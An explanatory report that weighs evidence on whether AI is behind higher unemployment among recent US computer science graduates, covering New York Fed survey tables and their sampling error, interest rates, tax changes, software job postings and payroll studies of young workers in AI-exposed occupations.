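# Unemployment among recent computer science graduates as evidence of AI displacement

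## What the New York Fed figures measure

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's web page on the labour market for recent college graduates includes a table of unemployment and pay by major. In 2025, many commentators took the table as a sign that artificial intelligence was eliminating entry-level jobs. Unemployment was 6.1 percent among recent graduates in computer science and 7.5 percent in computer engineering, compared with about 3 percent in art history. The ranking was startling because politicians and technology executives had spent a decade promoting computer science.

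The table records outcomes but not their causes, so it cannot by itself show which explanation is right. The current explanations are AI coding tools, the cuts in technology hiring after 2022, higher interest rates, a surplus of computing graduates and, more recently, remote work. The New York Times' *Goodbye, $165,000 tech jobs. Student coders seek work at Chipotle* (2025) linked the figures to AI programming tools combined with layoffs at companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. When the next edition of the table came out, CBS News' *These college majors have the highest earning potential and lowest unemployment rates* attributed much the same pattern to employers pulling back after expanding too fast during the pandemic.

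### Two surveys, two sets of numbers

The figures by major come from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large yearly Census Bureau survey that records what graduates studied. The New York Fed (2026) defines a recent graduate as someone aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, and excludes anyone still enrolled in school. Each edition of the table covers a single survey year, and a new one usually appears in February.

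Marginal Revolution's *USA employment facts of the day* (2025) points out that the edition behind the 2025 headlines describes 2023. The 6.1 percent figure reported in the summer of 2025 therefore came from people the Census Bureau had surveyed about two years earlier, when ChatGPT was at most about a year old.

The February 2026 edition of the New York Fed's table uses 2024 data. It puts unemployment among recent graduates at 7.0 percent in computer science and 7.8 percent in computer engineering. Ngo (2026), in *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*, counted 73 majors in the table, with anthropology's unemployment rate the highest at 7.9 percent.

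In September 2026, the Associated Press story *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) gave one later estimate, about 7.1 percent unemployment for computer science and computer engineering graduates combined. This figure very probably comes from the same 2024 survey, because the story's count of such graduates, about 362,000, is for 2024, and a weighted average of the two February rates comes to 7.1 percent if computer science graduates outnumber computer engineering graduates by about seven to one. On its usual schedule, the New York Fed will publish its table for 2025 around February 2027.

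The New York Fed also publishes an unemployment rate for all recent graduates, drawn from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. The CPS is smaller than the ACS but far more timely. It does not record college major, so this rate cannot be broken out for computer science graduates. The New York Fed put the rate at about 5.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter it had fallen to 5.2 percent, the lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a report by the local news site FingerLakes1.com.

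Comparing an ACS rate with a CPS rate can mislead. In the ACS table for 2024, unemployment was 7.0 percent among computer science graduates and 4.2 percent across all majors, a gap of 2.8 points. Comparing the same 7.0 percent with the CPS figure for early 2026 shrinks the gap to 1.3 points, only because the survey and the year have changed.

The CPS series can also change after publication. Poleg, who charts the series in *Graduate unemployment*, warns that new releases may revise recent observations, so a figure in an old news story may not match the current series for the same month.

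### Unemployment, underemployment and employment

The notes to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment Level* series define unemployed people as those who had no work in the survey's reference week, were available for work, and had made specific efforts to find a job within the previous four weeks. The search requirement does not apply to people who expect to be recalled from a layoff. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the number who are either working or unemployed, so a jobless graduate who has stopped looking is left out of both the numerator and the denominator.

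The underemployment rate is the share of employed graduates whose job does not typically require a college degree. The New York Fed classifies a job as a college job if at least half of the people doing it say a bachelor's degree is necessary.

The trade site Techstrong IT reproduced several rows of the 2024 table, shown here with the 2023 unemployment rates. Pay is the median for full-time workers aged 22 to 27 whose highest degree is a bachelor's.

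| Major | Unemployment, 2023 | Unemployment, 2024 | Underemployment, 2024 | Early-career pay, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 6.1% | 7.0% | 19.1% | $87,000 |
| Computer engineering | 7.5% | 7.8% | 15.8% | $90,000 |
| Philosophy | 3.2% | 5.1% | 47.1% | $52,000 |
| All majors | – | 4.2% | 39.4% | $58,000 |

Combining the unemployment and underemployment rates shows how many graduates have jobs that need a degree. Of every 100 computer science graduates who are working or looking for work, seven have no job, about 18 have a job that does not need a degree, and 75 have one that does. For philosophy graduates, the numbers are about 5, 45 and 50. Philosophy graduates therefore have a lower unemployment rate, the measure that made the headlines, but are much less likely to have a job that needs a degree.

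One common explanation for this pattern is that computer science graduates hold out for a job in their field. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, told Business Insider that they are "willing to sit it out" because technology pays better than most other industries, as Ngo relates. Hyperallergic's *Are Art History Majors More In Demand Than Computer Scientists?* suggests something similar, citing early-career pay of $80,000 in computer science against $45,000 in art history. A Marginal Revolution post raises the possibility that art history majors are not especially employable, but have such limited options that they do not search for long. A graduate who spends the summer applying to software companies counts as unemployed, while a classmate who takes a café job in June counts as employed, although the first may well end up earning twice as much.

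This is plausible, but it is Zhao's interpretation of the table, and testing it would require data on how long graduates search and which offers they turn down. It also explains a high unemployment rate better than a rising one. Computing paid well before 2023 too, so the prospect of high pay cannot by itself explain the increase. Holding out would, however, make the unemployment rate more sensitive to hiring. If graduates in other fields take whatever work they can find when openings are scarce, the shortage raises their underemployment rate, while computer science graduates who hold out are counted as unemployed. Holding out is therefore compatible with any of the proposed causes of the increase, including AI.

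The unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work, so economists often check it against the employment-to-population ratio, the share of everyone in a group who has a job. In *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, Waldron used CPS data to compare college graduates aged 22 to 27 with people of the same age who had no four-year degree. In 2006 the graduates' unemployment rate was 3.8 points lower, and by the first half of 2025 that advantage had halved to 1.9 points. Over the same period, their lead in the employment-to-population ratio barely changed, going from 10.6 points to 10.7. More of the non-graduates had left the labour force, which lowered their unemployment rate without adding to the number in work.

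### How precise the figures are

The most pointed criticism of the 2025 headlines came from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US policy research organisation. EIG's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* points out that the ACS is a large survey but includes few people aged 22 to 27 with any one major. EIG calculated 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of values statistically compatible with the sample estimates, using weights that the Census Bureau supplies for this purpose. The headline rate for computer engineering was 7.5 percent, with an interval of about 4 to 11 percent. According to EIG, that range covers conditions from the depths of the Great Recession to the booming job market of 2019. The intervals were 2 to 12 percent for physics and 0 to 13 percent for public policy.

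Given these intervals, the rise in the computer engineering rate in the 2026 update, from 7.5 to 7.8 percent, cannot be distinguished from no change. A 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The one for computer engineering is 7 points wide, so its standard error is 3.5 / 1.96, or about 1.8 points. If the 2024 estimate is equally imprecise and the two estimates are independent, their difference has a standard error of √2 × 1.8, or about 2.5 points. The rate would then have to move by about 5 points to rule out chance at the usual threshold. The observed rise of 0.3 points is also compatible with a true fall of a few points.

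Computer science is a bigger major, so its estimate should be more precise. If the seven-to-one ratio implied by the Associated Press figure is about right, and precision improves with the square root of the sample size, the standard error for computer science would be around 0.7 points. A change between two years would then have to be roughly 1.9 points to be statistically significant. The actual increase, from 6.1 to 7.0 percent, was 0.9 points. This calculation is rough, but it would have to overstate the threshold by a factor of about two for the increase to be significant.

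Other majors show how much the table changes from one edition to the next. Between the 2023 and 2024 data, anthropology fell from 9.4 to 7.9 percent and philosophy rose from 3.2 to 5.1. Art history, which served as the contrast in 2025 with a rate of 3 percent, had a rate of 8 percent in the 2024 edition, when The Art Newspaper ran the headline *Art history grads face highest rates of unemployment in the US* (2024). No one has attributed that drop to a surge in demand for art historians. Ranking the majors makes the problem worse, because the top and bottom of a list of 73 noisy estimates will tend to include majors whose samples happened to be unusual that year.

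A broader category that EIG examined gives better evidence than either headline figure that unemployment among computing graduates worsened. The category, "computer and information sciences", pools six majors and so has a larger sample. Unemployment among its recent graduates rose from just under 4 percent in 2022 to just under 6 percent in 2023, which EIG called substantial.

EIG also looked at the employment-to-population ratio for the same group, which was 90 percent in 2023. That was more than one percent lower than in 2022, but higher than in any year of the decade before the pandemic. With unemployment just under 6 percent, roughly 90 of every 100 graduates were working, 5 or 6 were looking for work, and 4 or 5 were doing neither. Employment appears to have fallen by less than unemployment rose, which would mean that part of the rise came from more people looking for work rather than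 fewer people having jobs. The published figures are too rounded to put much weight on that.

The 90 percent figure is only partly reassuring, because it counts a restaurant job the same as a software job and the data end in 2023. EIG itself thought prospects for these graduates had probably worsened since then, given the layoffs at large technology companies in 2023 and 2024.

### Comparing majors by AI exposure

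If AI caused the rise in unemployment among computing graduates, there should be some sign of a similar rise among other graduates whose work AI can do. Testing this requires a measure of AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do. A major's score is the weighted average of the scores for the jobs its graduates usually take. Suppose 60 percent of a major's graduates become programmers, with a score of 0.8, and 40 percent become managers, with a score of 0.4. The major then scores 0.64. Exposure does not measure whether employers have adopted AI, or whether they use it to replace staff or to help them.

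In a guest post for Employ America, a US economic policy group, Will Raderman looked at whether majors highly exposed to AI had larger increases in unemployment. For each major in the New York Fed's table, he subtracted the average unemployment rate for 2017 and 2018 from the 2023 rate. He took the exposure scores for majors from Timmerman (2025), which combined existing scores for occupations with the National Survey of College Graduates.

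Unemployment rose in computer science, computer engineering and chemistry, but fell in mathematics, accounting and business analytics, all of which Timmerman also rates as highly exposed to AI. Four of the ten majors with the largest falls in unemployment were in engineering, where Timmerman finds high exposure to image-generating systems. Raderman concluded that outcomes by major do not appear to be correlated with exposure to AI.

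It is a useful check on the broad claim that AI was already hurting exposed graduates in general by 2023, but it does not rule out a narrower one. AI tools may have become good enough at programming before they became good enough at accounting. Unemployment would then rise first among computing graduates, and a score that groups the two subjects together would not show this.

The table's imprecision also affects the comparison. If every year's figure for a major the size of computer engineering has a standard error of 1.8 points, then the change from the 2017–18 average to 2023 has a standard error of about 2.2, and most changes smaller than 4 points could be chance. Noise that large can easily hide a modest correlation. The data also end in 2023, and by Raderman's own account only 3.7 percent of firms reported using AI that September. One would therefore expect no damage that year if AI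 does not displace graduates, or if it does but most employers had yet to start using it.

Even a strong correlation would not have proved displacement, because majors differ in many ways besides exposure. Computer science graduates depend heavily on one industry, which was cutting back for other reasons, and their numbers had been growing quickly. A single comparison across majors cannot separate these influences from AI, because they all affect the same graduates at the same time. Separating them requires data that follow more and less exposed majors over several years, before and after the tools spread, ideally from records large enough to avoid the ACS's sampling problem. Later research on more recent graduates has produced less reassuring results than Raderman's. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points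 among new graduates of the most exposed majors.

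## Timing, job openings and the supply of graduates

The proposed causes of the rise in unemployment did not all begin at the same time, so their dates can help distinguish them. The main argument against blaming AI is that software hiring began to fall in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This timing is good evidence that AI did not start the slump, but weaker evidence that AI has not prolonged it.

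### The proposed causes and their dates

US companies over-hired software engineers before they cut back. By late 2021, they were hiring at about double the 2016 rate, according to LinkedIn figures in *Learning to Code in 2026*, a data round-up from Boot.dev, which sells programming courses. Hiring then slowed sharply from mid-2022 to late 2023. An overstaffed company can shrink by not replacing people who leave, which spares existing staff but shuts out new graduates. Much of the correction seems to have happened this way. Employment in computer systems design peaked at 2.48 million in March 2023 and had fallen only 5 percent by September 2026, according to official figures cited in *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026), while job openings fell by more than two-thirds.

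The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates on 16 March 2022, and its policy rate went from 0.08 percent to 5.33 percent in about a year and a half. Higher rates make software projects less attractive because they cost money now and earn it later. A project that costs $1 million today and returns $1.2 million in five years is worth doing when rates are near zero. At 5 percent, that future $1.2 million is worth only about $940,000 today, so the company is better off not hiring the engineers. Start-ups that depend on venture funding face the same problem through their investors.

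A change to Section 174 of the US tax code also took effect in tax year 2022. It required companies to spread the deduction for domestic research spending, including software developers' salaries, over five years. Previously, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers owed no tax on profits. Under the new rule, it could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on at least $800,000 it had already spent. Congress reversed the rule in July 2025. The change could plausibly have reduced hiring of developers, and the date fits, but Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) call this a hypothesis in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the rule's effect on employment.

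AI coding tools arrived last and improved gradually. GitHub's Copilot, which completed lines of code as programmers typed, became publicly available in June 2022. ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022, but OpenAI did not launch its version for large companies until August 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out in *Looking for the Ladder* that in the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large US businesses even planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months. Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that carries out programming tasks from plain-language instructions, was released in February 2025. According to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), AI agents were involved in one in three proposed code changes on GitHub by October 2026, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier. By then, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories.

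If AI were the main cause, one would therefore expect little damage in 2023 and much more from 2025 onwards.

### Software job openings since 2022

The job site Indeed publishes a daily index of US software development postings, set to 100 on 1 February 2020. The values below come from Pallás, Boot.dev and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's copy of the index, FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026). The figure for ChatGPT's release is based on Pallás's calculation that postings had fallen 39 percent from their peak by then.

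| Date | Index | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2022 | 233.8 | Peak, 16 days before the first rate rise |
| 30 November 2022 | about 143 | Release of ChatGPT |
| August 2023 | about 79 | Launch of ChatGPT Enterprise |
| 17 May 2025 | 61.1 | Lowest point, three months after Claude Code |
| 1 May 2026 | 72.1 | |
| October 2026 (average) | 79.4 | |
| Mid-November 2026 | 81.6 | Latest value |

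Pallás calculates that 53 percent of the fall in software postings from peak to low came before ChatGPT's release. Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025), which covers a broader group of technology jobs, puts the share at nearly half. But measuring the fall in index points gives more weight to the early losses, because the index was higher then. In percentage terms, software postings fell by 39 percent before the release and by another 57 percent after it. At the release they were still about 43 percent above their pre-pandemic level of 100. The end of the boom can explain a return to 100, but a fall to 61 needs a further explanation, such as overstaffed companies cutting hiring below normal, high interest rates or AI.

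The timing of the fall in job postings after ChatGPT's release is evidence against AI as the main cause. Postings fell by about 44 percent between the release and August 2023, before most companies could have made serious use of AI. They fell by a further 23 percent over the next 21 months, as the tools became much better. Since May 2025, they have risen by a third, even as AI agents have written a growing share of the world's code.

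The 6.1 percent unemployment rate that made headlines in 2025 comes from the New York Fed's table for 2023, when software openings were collapsing and AI tools were still unreliable. AI is therefore a poor explanation for that figure. It is a more plausible explanation for what has happened since, but the only later edition of the table covers 2024.

The recovery in postings has also done little for new graduates. Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 percent, and some jobs were in both groups. In the first quarter of 2026, only 4.5 percent of software postings were entry-level. In LinkedIn's hiring data, which track people starting jobs, the hiring rate for entry-level software engineers was 22 percent below its 2016 average at the end of 2025, compared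 with 7 percent below for all software engineers.

Job postings are an imperfect guide to hiring because one posting can lead to several hires or none. The recruiting software company Greenhouse estimated that 18 to 22 percent of the postings on its platform were "ghost jobs" that employers never filled.

### Evidence that the decline began before ChatGPT

Iscenko and Curto Millet, both economists at Google, make the timing argument for AI-exposed occupations in general. Using 238 million US job postings collected by the data company Lightcast, they find that openings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell steeply for the rest of the year. They attribute the fall to interest rates. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the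 least exposed occupations. They describe these sectors as the most sensitive to the cost of capital. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs therefore also largely means comparing jobs that are more and less sensitive to interest rates.

They also find that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which counts against the view that AI replaces beginners first. To explain why employment still fell most among the youngest workers, they imagine an occupation with equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65 that stops hiring for a year and dismisses no one. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, while older four-year age groups stay the same size.

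The example shows that a general hiring freeze can look like a decline specific to young workers. It doesn't show what caused the freeze, and a freeze caused by AI would produce the same pattern. The finding about parallel declines also rests on data that end in August 2025. In Indeed Hiring Lab's figures for the whole economy, postings at different levels of seniority moved similarly until early 2026, when senior postings rose considerably. By May 2026, senior postings were 13.5 percent above their January 2025 level, while entry-level postings were about 6 percent below theirs. AI could explain this divergence, but so could remote work, which a later section covers.

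Frank and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in January 2026, reach a similar conclusion about timing from different records. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each broad group of occupations, and scored each group for AI exposure. Computing and mathematics scored highest, at 0.74, and construction lowest, at 0.07. Workers in exposed occupations usually face a much lower risk of unemployment than others, but the gap began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In the most exposed groups, the risk rose before ChatGPT's release and then levelled off.

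Frank and colleagues also tested interest rates directly. In a model without them, AI exposure appears to have a large effect on unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release. When they allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently from others, the effect of exposure after the release was no longer statistically significant. This result is helpful but not decisive, because the country has one policy rate, and it climbed steeply in the same period in which ChatGPT appeared, which makes the two effects hard to separate. California and Washington, where much of the software industry is based, are exceptions. The risk for computing workers there rose after the release, and Frank and colleagues accept that timing cannot rule out AI as a cause in those states.

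Many new graduates cannot claim unemployment insurance, so the paper uses 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. It compares each graduating class's share of new jobs in highly exposed occupations with its share of all new jobs. If the class of 2022 took 10 percent of all the jobs started in a month but only 9 percent of the highly exposed ones, its share of exposed jobs would be 10 percent lower than its share of all jobs. In the first four months after graduation, the classes of 2013 to 2020 all took a larger share of highly exposed jobs than of all new jobs. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did significantly worse than those earlier classes, and their shortfall began before ChatGPT was released.

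For the class of 2021, the shortfall began in its first few months on the job market, when software hiring was booming and interest rates were still near zero. AI cannot explain that early shortfall, and neither can the later rate rises or technology job cuts. Graduates delayed by the pandemic may have been taking jobs exposed to AI at the same time, reducing the 2021 class's share. The same classes also fell short in well-paid jobs generally, so the problem was not specific to work that AI can do.

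Frank and colleagues also scored university courses for AI exposure, meaning how closely their stated aims matched tasks that AI can help with. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more exposed coursework found jobs sooner and earned slightly more, the opposite of what one would expect if AI had made their skills worthless. The differences were tiny, with one standard deviation more exposure associated with a job search about 0.02 standard deviations shorter. The course descriptions also date from 2017 or earlier, and stronger students may have chosen the more exposed programmes. In the same analysis, the extra pay associated with a more exposed first job fell by about 70 percent after the release, which fits displacement better.

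### Comparing jobs within the same industry

The strongest evidence from job postings that AI has reduced demand comes from *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, a September 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study by Dodini and Smith. They compared occupations in Texas by the share of their tasks that AI can automate, which they judged from how people use Anthropic's Claude. They made these comparisons only within industries, so a slump across the technology sector should not affect the result. For every additional 10 percentage points in the share of automatable tasks, an occupation's postings had fallen by an extra 5 percent by the end of 2023 and by an extra 8 percent or so by early 2025. National results were similar.

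Companies that operated throughout the period cut back by similar amounts, so the decline did not come from older companies closing or new ones needing fewer people. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced total online postings in Texas by 1.8 percent in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025. The implied effect on programmers is larger because software jobs are among the most exposed to AI. A companion article, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith 2026), links this lower demand to graduates' difficulties.

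In May, economists at the New York Fed had reached a different conclusion using the same company's postings and an exposure measure also developed by Anthropic. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports that openings in exposed occupations began to fall behind others before 2022, with no clear break after ChatGPT's release, and that the gap stopped widening after 2023. Both studies use a form of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. The method can isolate the effect of AI only if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and the New York Fed's results suggest that they were already diverging nationally.

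Comparing jobs within an industry removes most of the interest-rate effect that Iscenko and Curto Millet describe, because that effect works through the sectors where workers exposed to AI are employed. It does not remove causes that affect programmers more than their colleagues. Section 174 raised the cost of developers in particular, and companies that had hired too many developers would cut developer openings first. The timing also weakens the Dallas Fed's interpretation a little, because more than half of the relative decline up to early 2025 had occurred by the end of 2023, when few companies were making serious use of AI. Employers might have hired less because they expected better tools, but Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who learned that AI could do more than they had thought did not change their hiring plans.

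By contrast, Liu and Webber (2026), in the Federal Reserve Board note *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, look at companies' actual use of AI rather than exposure to it. They find no drop in total postings at companies or in industries that use AI more. These companies may be advertising fewer programming jobs and more of other kinds. That would reconcile the two results, but computer science graduates would still have fewer programming jobs to apply for.

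The decline began too early for ChatGPT to have started it, but AI may still have prolonged it. The correction after the boom may have been largely over by 2024, with AI then replacing some of the hiring that would otherwise have resumed. In that case, the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations would stay open without widening, which is roughly what the New York Fed found. Indeed Hiring Lab suggested in July 2025 that AI might be a reason technology postings had not recovered.

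Postings have since begun to recover, most strongly in the occupations most exposed to AI, which makes a general loss of demand for software work less likely. But the recovery is mainly in senior jobs, so demand for beginners may still have fallen. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest part of young workers' worsening position between April 2023 and December 2025 to a fall in job openings overall, and a meaningful share to demand for AI-related jobs, particularly among new college graduates.

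### The number of graduates

More people were competing for jobs as openings fell. Hollingsworth and Forster report that the number of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates tripled in a decade, reaching about 362,000 in 2024. If almost all of them were working or looking for work, an unemployment rate of 7 percent means about 25,000 were unemployed and about 337,000 had jobs.

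A decade earlier there were about 121,000 such graduates, so the number with jobs grew at least 2.8-fold by 2024. Many of the new jobs required a degree. About 75% of computer science graduates in the labour force had a job of that kind, and the same share of 362,000 is about 270,000, more than twice the entire group a decade earlier. EIG's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* adds that the share of young computing graduates working in computing and mathematical occupations was less than a percentage point lower in 2023 and 2024 than before the pandemic. That share covers only graduates with jobs, so it would miss any who were unemployed while waiting for a job in their field.

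Lowering the unemployment rate among recent computer science graduates from 7 percent to the 4.2 percent average for all majors would have taken about 10,000 more jobs. That is only 4 percent of the growth in the number of graduates over the decade, so slightly fewer graduates or slightly more hiring would have closed the gap.

However, the growing supply of graduates cannot alone explain the sudden rise in unemployment. The number of graduates tripled in ten years, growing by about 12 percent a year, and until 2022 the labour market absorbed that growth with little trouble. Unemployment in the broader computing category then rose by about 2 percentage points in a single year, as job openings collapsed. The growth in graduate numbers made the fall in hiring more damaging, because employers would have needed to keep adding jobs just to hold the unemployment rate steady.

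The hiring boom probably added few computer science graduates before 2024. A student attracted by the salaries of 2021 who started a four-year degree that autumn would have graduated in the spring of 2025. Neither edition of the table discussed so far includes that student, who will first appear in the one due in early 2027.

Undergraduate enrolment fell by 11 percent in computer science and 26 percent in computer programming in 2025, according to The Economist's *Is AI putting graduates out of work already?* (2026). EIG found that enrolment fell by 8 percent in the broader category of computer and information sciences, but rose slightly across highly AI-exposed degrees as a whole because engineering and business gained students. Students seem to be avoiding computing in particular, rather than every subject that leads to work AI can do.

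Such changes take years to reach employers. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei, who says that students need time to see how earlier graduates fare and find it hard to reverse choices made early in college. Mei thinks the response may be faster this time because AI is so prominent. But most students who entered college in the autumn of 2025 will graduate in 2029. The New York Fed's group of recent graduates spans six years of age, so if each year contributes equally, a class that is 10 percent smaller shrinks the group by less than 2 percent. If the table keeps its usual schedule, data for 2029 will appear in early 2031.

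## What employer and graduate records show

Household surveys include few graduates in any one major, but employers' payroll and earnings records cover millions of workers. Three large studies of these records find that young people in AI-exposed work have fallen behind their peers since late 2022. These studies are the strongest evidence that AI is displacing beginners. Their main weakness is that technology companies cut hiring at about the same time, which would have hurt many of the same people.

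### Why AI might affect beginners first

Language models learn from text, so they are best at work that relies on knowledge someone has written down. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson points out that new graduates rely on the same kind of knowledge. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge learned on the job, which AI largely lacks. For example, a new programmer might be asked to write a function that converts dates from one format to another, which is easy to specify and check, while a senior engineer might have to work out why customers keep entering the wrong dates.

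A company that needs fewer beginners can hire fewer without dismissing anyone. Suppose a team loses five junior engineers a year to promotions and other employers, and normally hires five replacements. If AI allows the team to manage with two, three graduates who would have joined have to look elsewhere.

This argument is not proof, for two reasons. AI could increase hiring if it made software so much cheaper that customers bought far more of it. Brynjolfsson himself also notes that companies tend to cut junior roles first in any downturn, so beginners would probably have suffered most even without AI.

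Researchers try to separate these possibilities with difference-in-differences. For example, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. For every 100 young workers they started with, the more exposed occupations ended up with 89, about 19 percent fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the less exposed ones.

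This comparison removes the effects of anything that hit both groups of occupations equally, such as an economy-wide slowdown. Comparing young workers with older ones in the same occupations also removes the effects of anything that hit all ages equally. The remaining difference could still come from something other than AI that mainly affected young people in exposed jobs, such as the hiring freeze at technology companies.

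### Payroll records from ADP

The 19 percent shortfall comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at companies that appear in the data throughout the period. They compared the most exposed two-fifths of occupations with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

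Earlier versions of the study reported a gap of 13 percent, using data up to July 2025, and 16 percent, using data up to September. Those estimates adjusted for shocks to individual companies, so comparing them with the latest figure exaggerates how quickly the gap has grown. On the simpler measure used now, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has since widened by 4 points, in a year when interest rates were no longer rising and software job openings had begun to recover. That growth is hard to explain as a delayed effect of the 2022 rate rises.

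The gap comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs in both the most and the least exposed occupations. A general hiring freeze could produce a similar gap if exposed occupations relied more on new graduates to fill their youngest age group. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a gap in jobs that do not require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21, where exposed and unexposed occupations differ less in how much they depend on new entrants.

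Anthropic's data on how people use Claude distinguish between uses that automate a task and uses that help someone do it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation score, but had almost no relationship with uses that help people. The link with automation was weaker among older workers, as one would expect if AI were replacing beginners' work.

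Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the technology slump explains the results. Their estimate was almost unchanged when they removed computer occupations, and it shrank only slightly when they removed technology companies. Young people in other exposed jobs, such as customer service, have therefore also lost ground. But this check is weaker evidence about computer science graduates, because it removes the jobs that most of them want. AI could be reducing hiring in customer service while the end of the boom accounts for most of the decline in programming.

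Regional differences are also ambiguous. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 21 percent in the West, compared with 7 percent in the South. It also fell further in states where people use Claude most. Heavy AI use could be the reason, but the West also has much of the technology industry.

The table shows how the estimated gap for 22- to 25-year-olds changes when the model controls for other characteristics of occupations. The gap is between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at companies present in the data since 2018. The confidence intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

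| Characteristics taken into account | Employment gap | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, but the measure of sensitivity to them predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss much of the effect on software companies.

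Education matters far more, and adjusting for it halves the gap. AI may be replacing knowledge that people acquire at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. Or something else, such as disruption to their studies during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates, in which case the smaller estimate is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range.

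The lower end of the range deserves some weight for computer science graduates. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall, with little difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI. That looks more like a problem for graduates in general than one specific to jobs that AI can do.

By mid-2020, early in the pandemic, exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on other occupations compared with 2018 and 2019. They have since lost about 30 points. The pandemic gain was gone by about November 2022, and the further loss of 17 points left them well below where they had started. A simple return to normal would have stopped at the old level, although companies that had over-hired could plausibly have cut back further.

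ADP's clients are not typical of the economy and include few very small companies. In the American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2 points from 2022 to 2024, with a confidence interval that includes zero. In ADP's records, it was 13 points over the same period. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference. In professional, information and financial services, however, the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 in ADP's records. Many computing graduates work in these industries, so the ADP sample is probably a better guide to their prospects than to those of young workers in general.

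Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and not as estimates of what AI has caused.

### Hiring records by industry

Government records are not limited to one payroll company's clients. Tucker's April 2026 paper, *You're (not) Hired*, uses Census Bureau data that match employers with their employees. The data identify a worker's industry but not their occupation, so Tucker grouped workers by industry and state. For example, an accountant and a programmer at the same software publisher in Texas would be in the same group.

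After statistical adjustment, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth of these groups fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. Their employment remained stable in less exposed industries. The decline came mainly from fewer hires, as in the ADP data. Gioino (2026) reports in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up* that the most exposed industries are concentrated in software and information technology. However, Tucker found the same association between exposure and falling employment among young workers in most sectors.

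The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, which slowed the decline in employment but did not restore the lost jobs. The rate is the number of hires divided by the number of workers, so a smaller workforce needs fewer hires to reach the same rate. An industry with 100 young workers that hires 20 in a quarter has a rate of 20 percent. If its young workforce shrinks to 88, it can return to that rate by hiring about 18.

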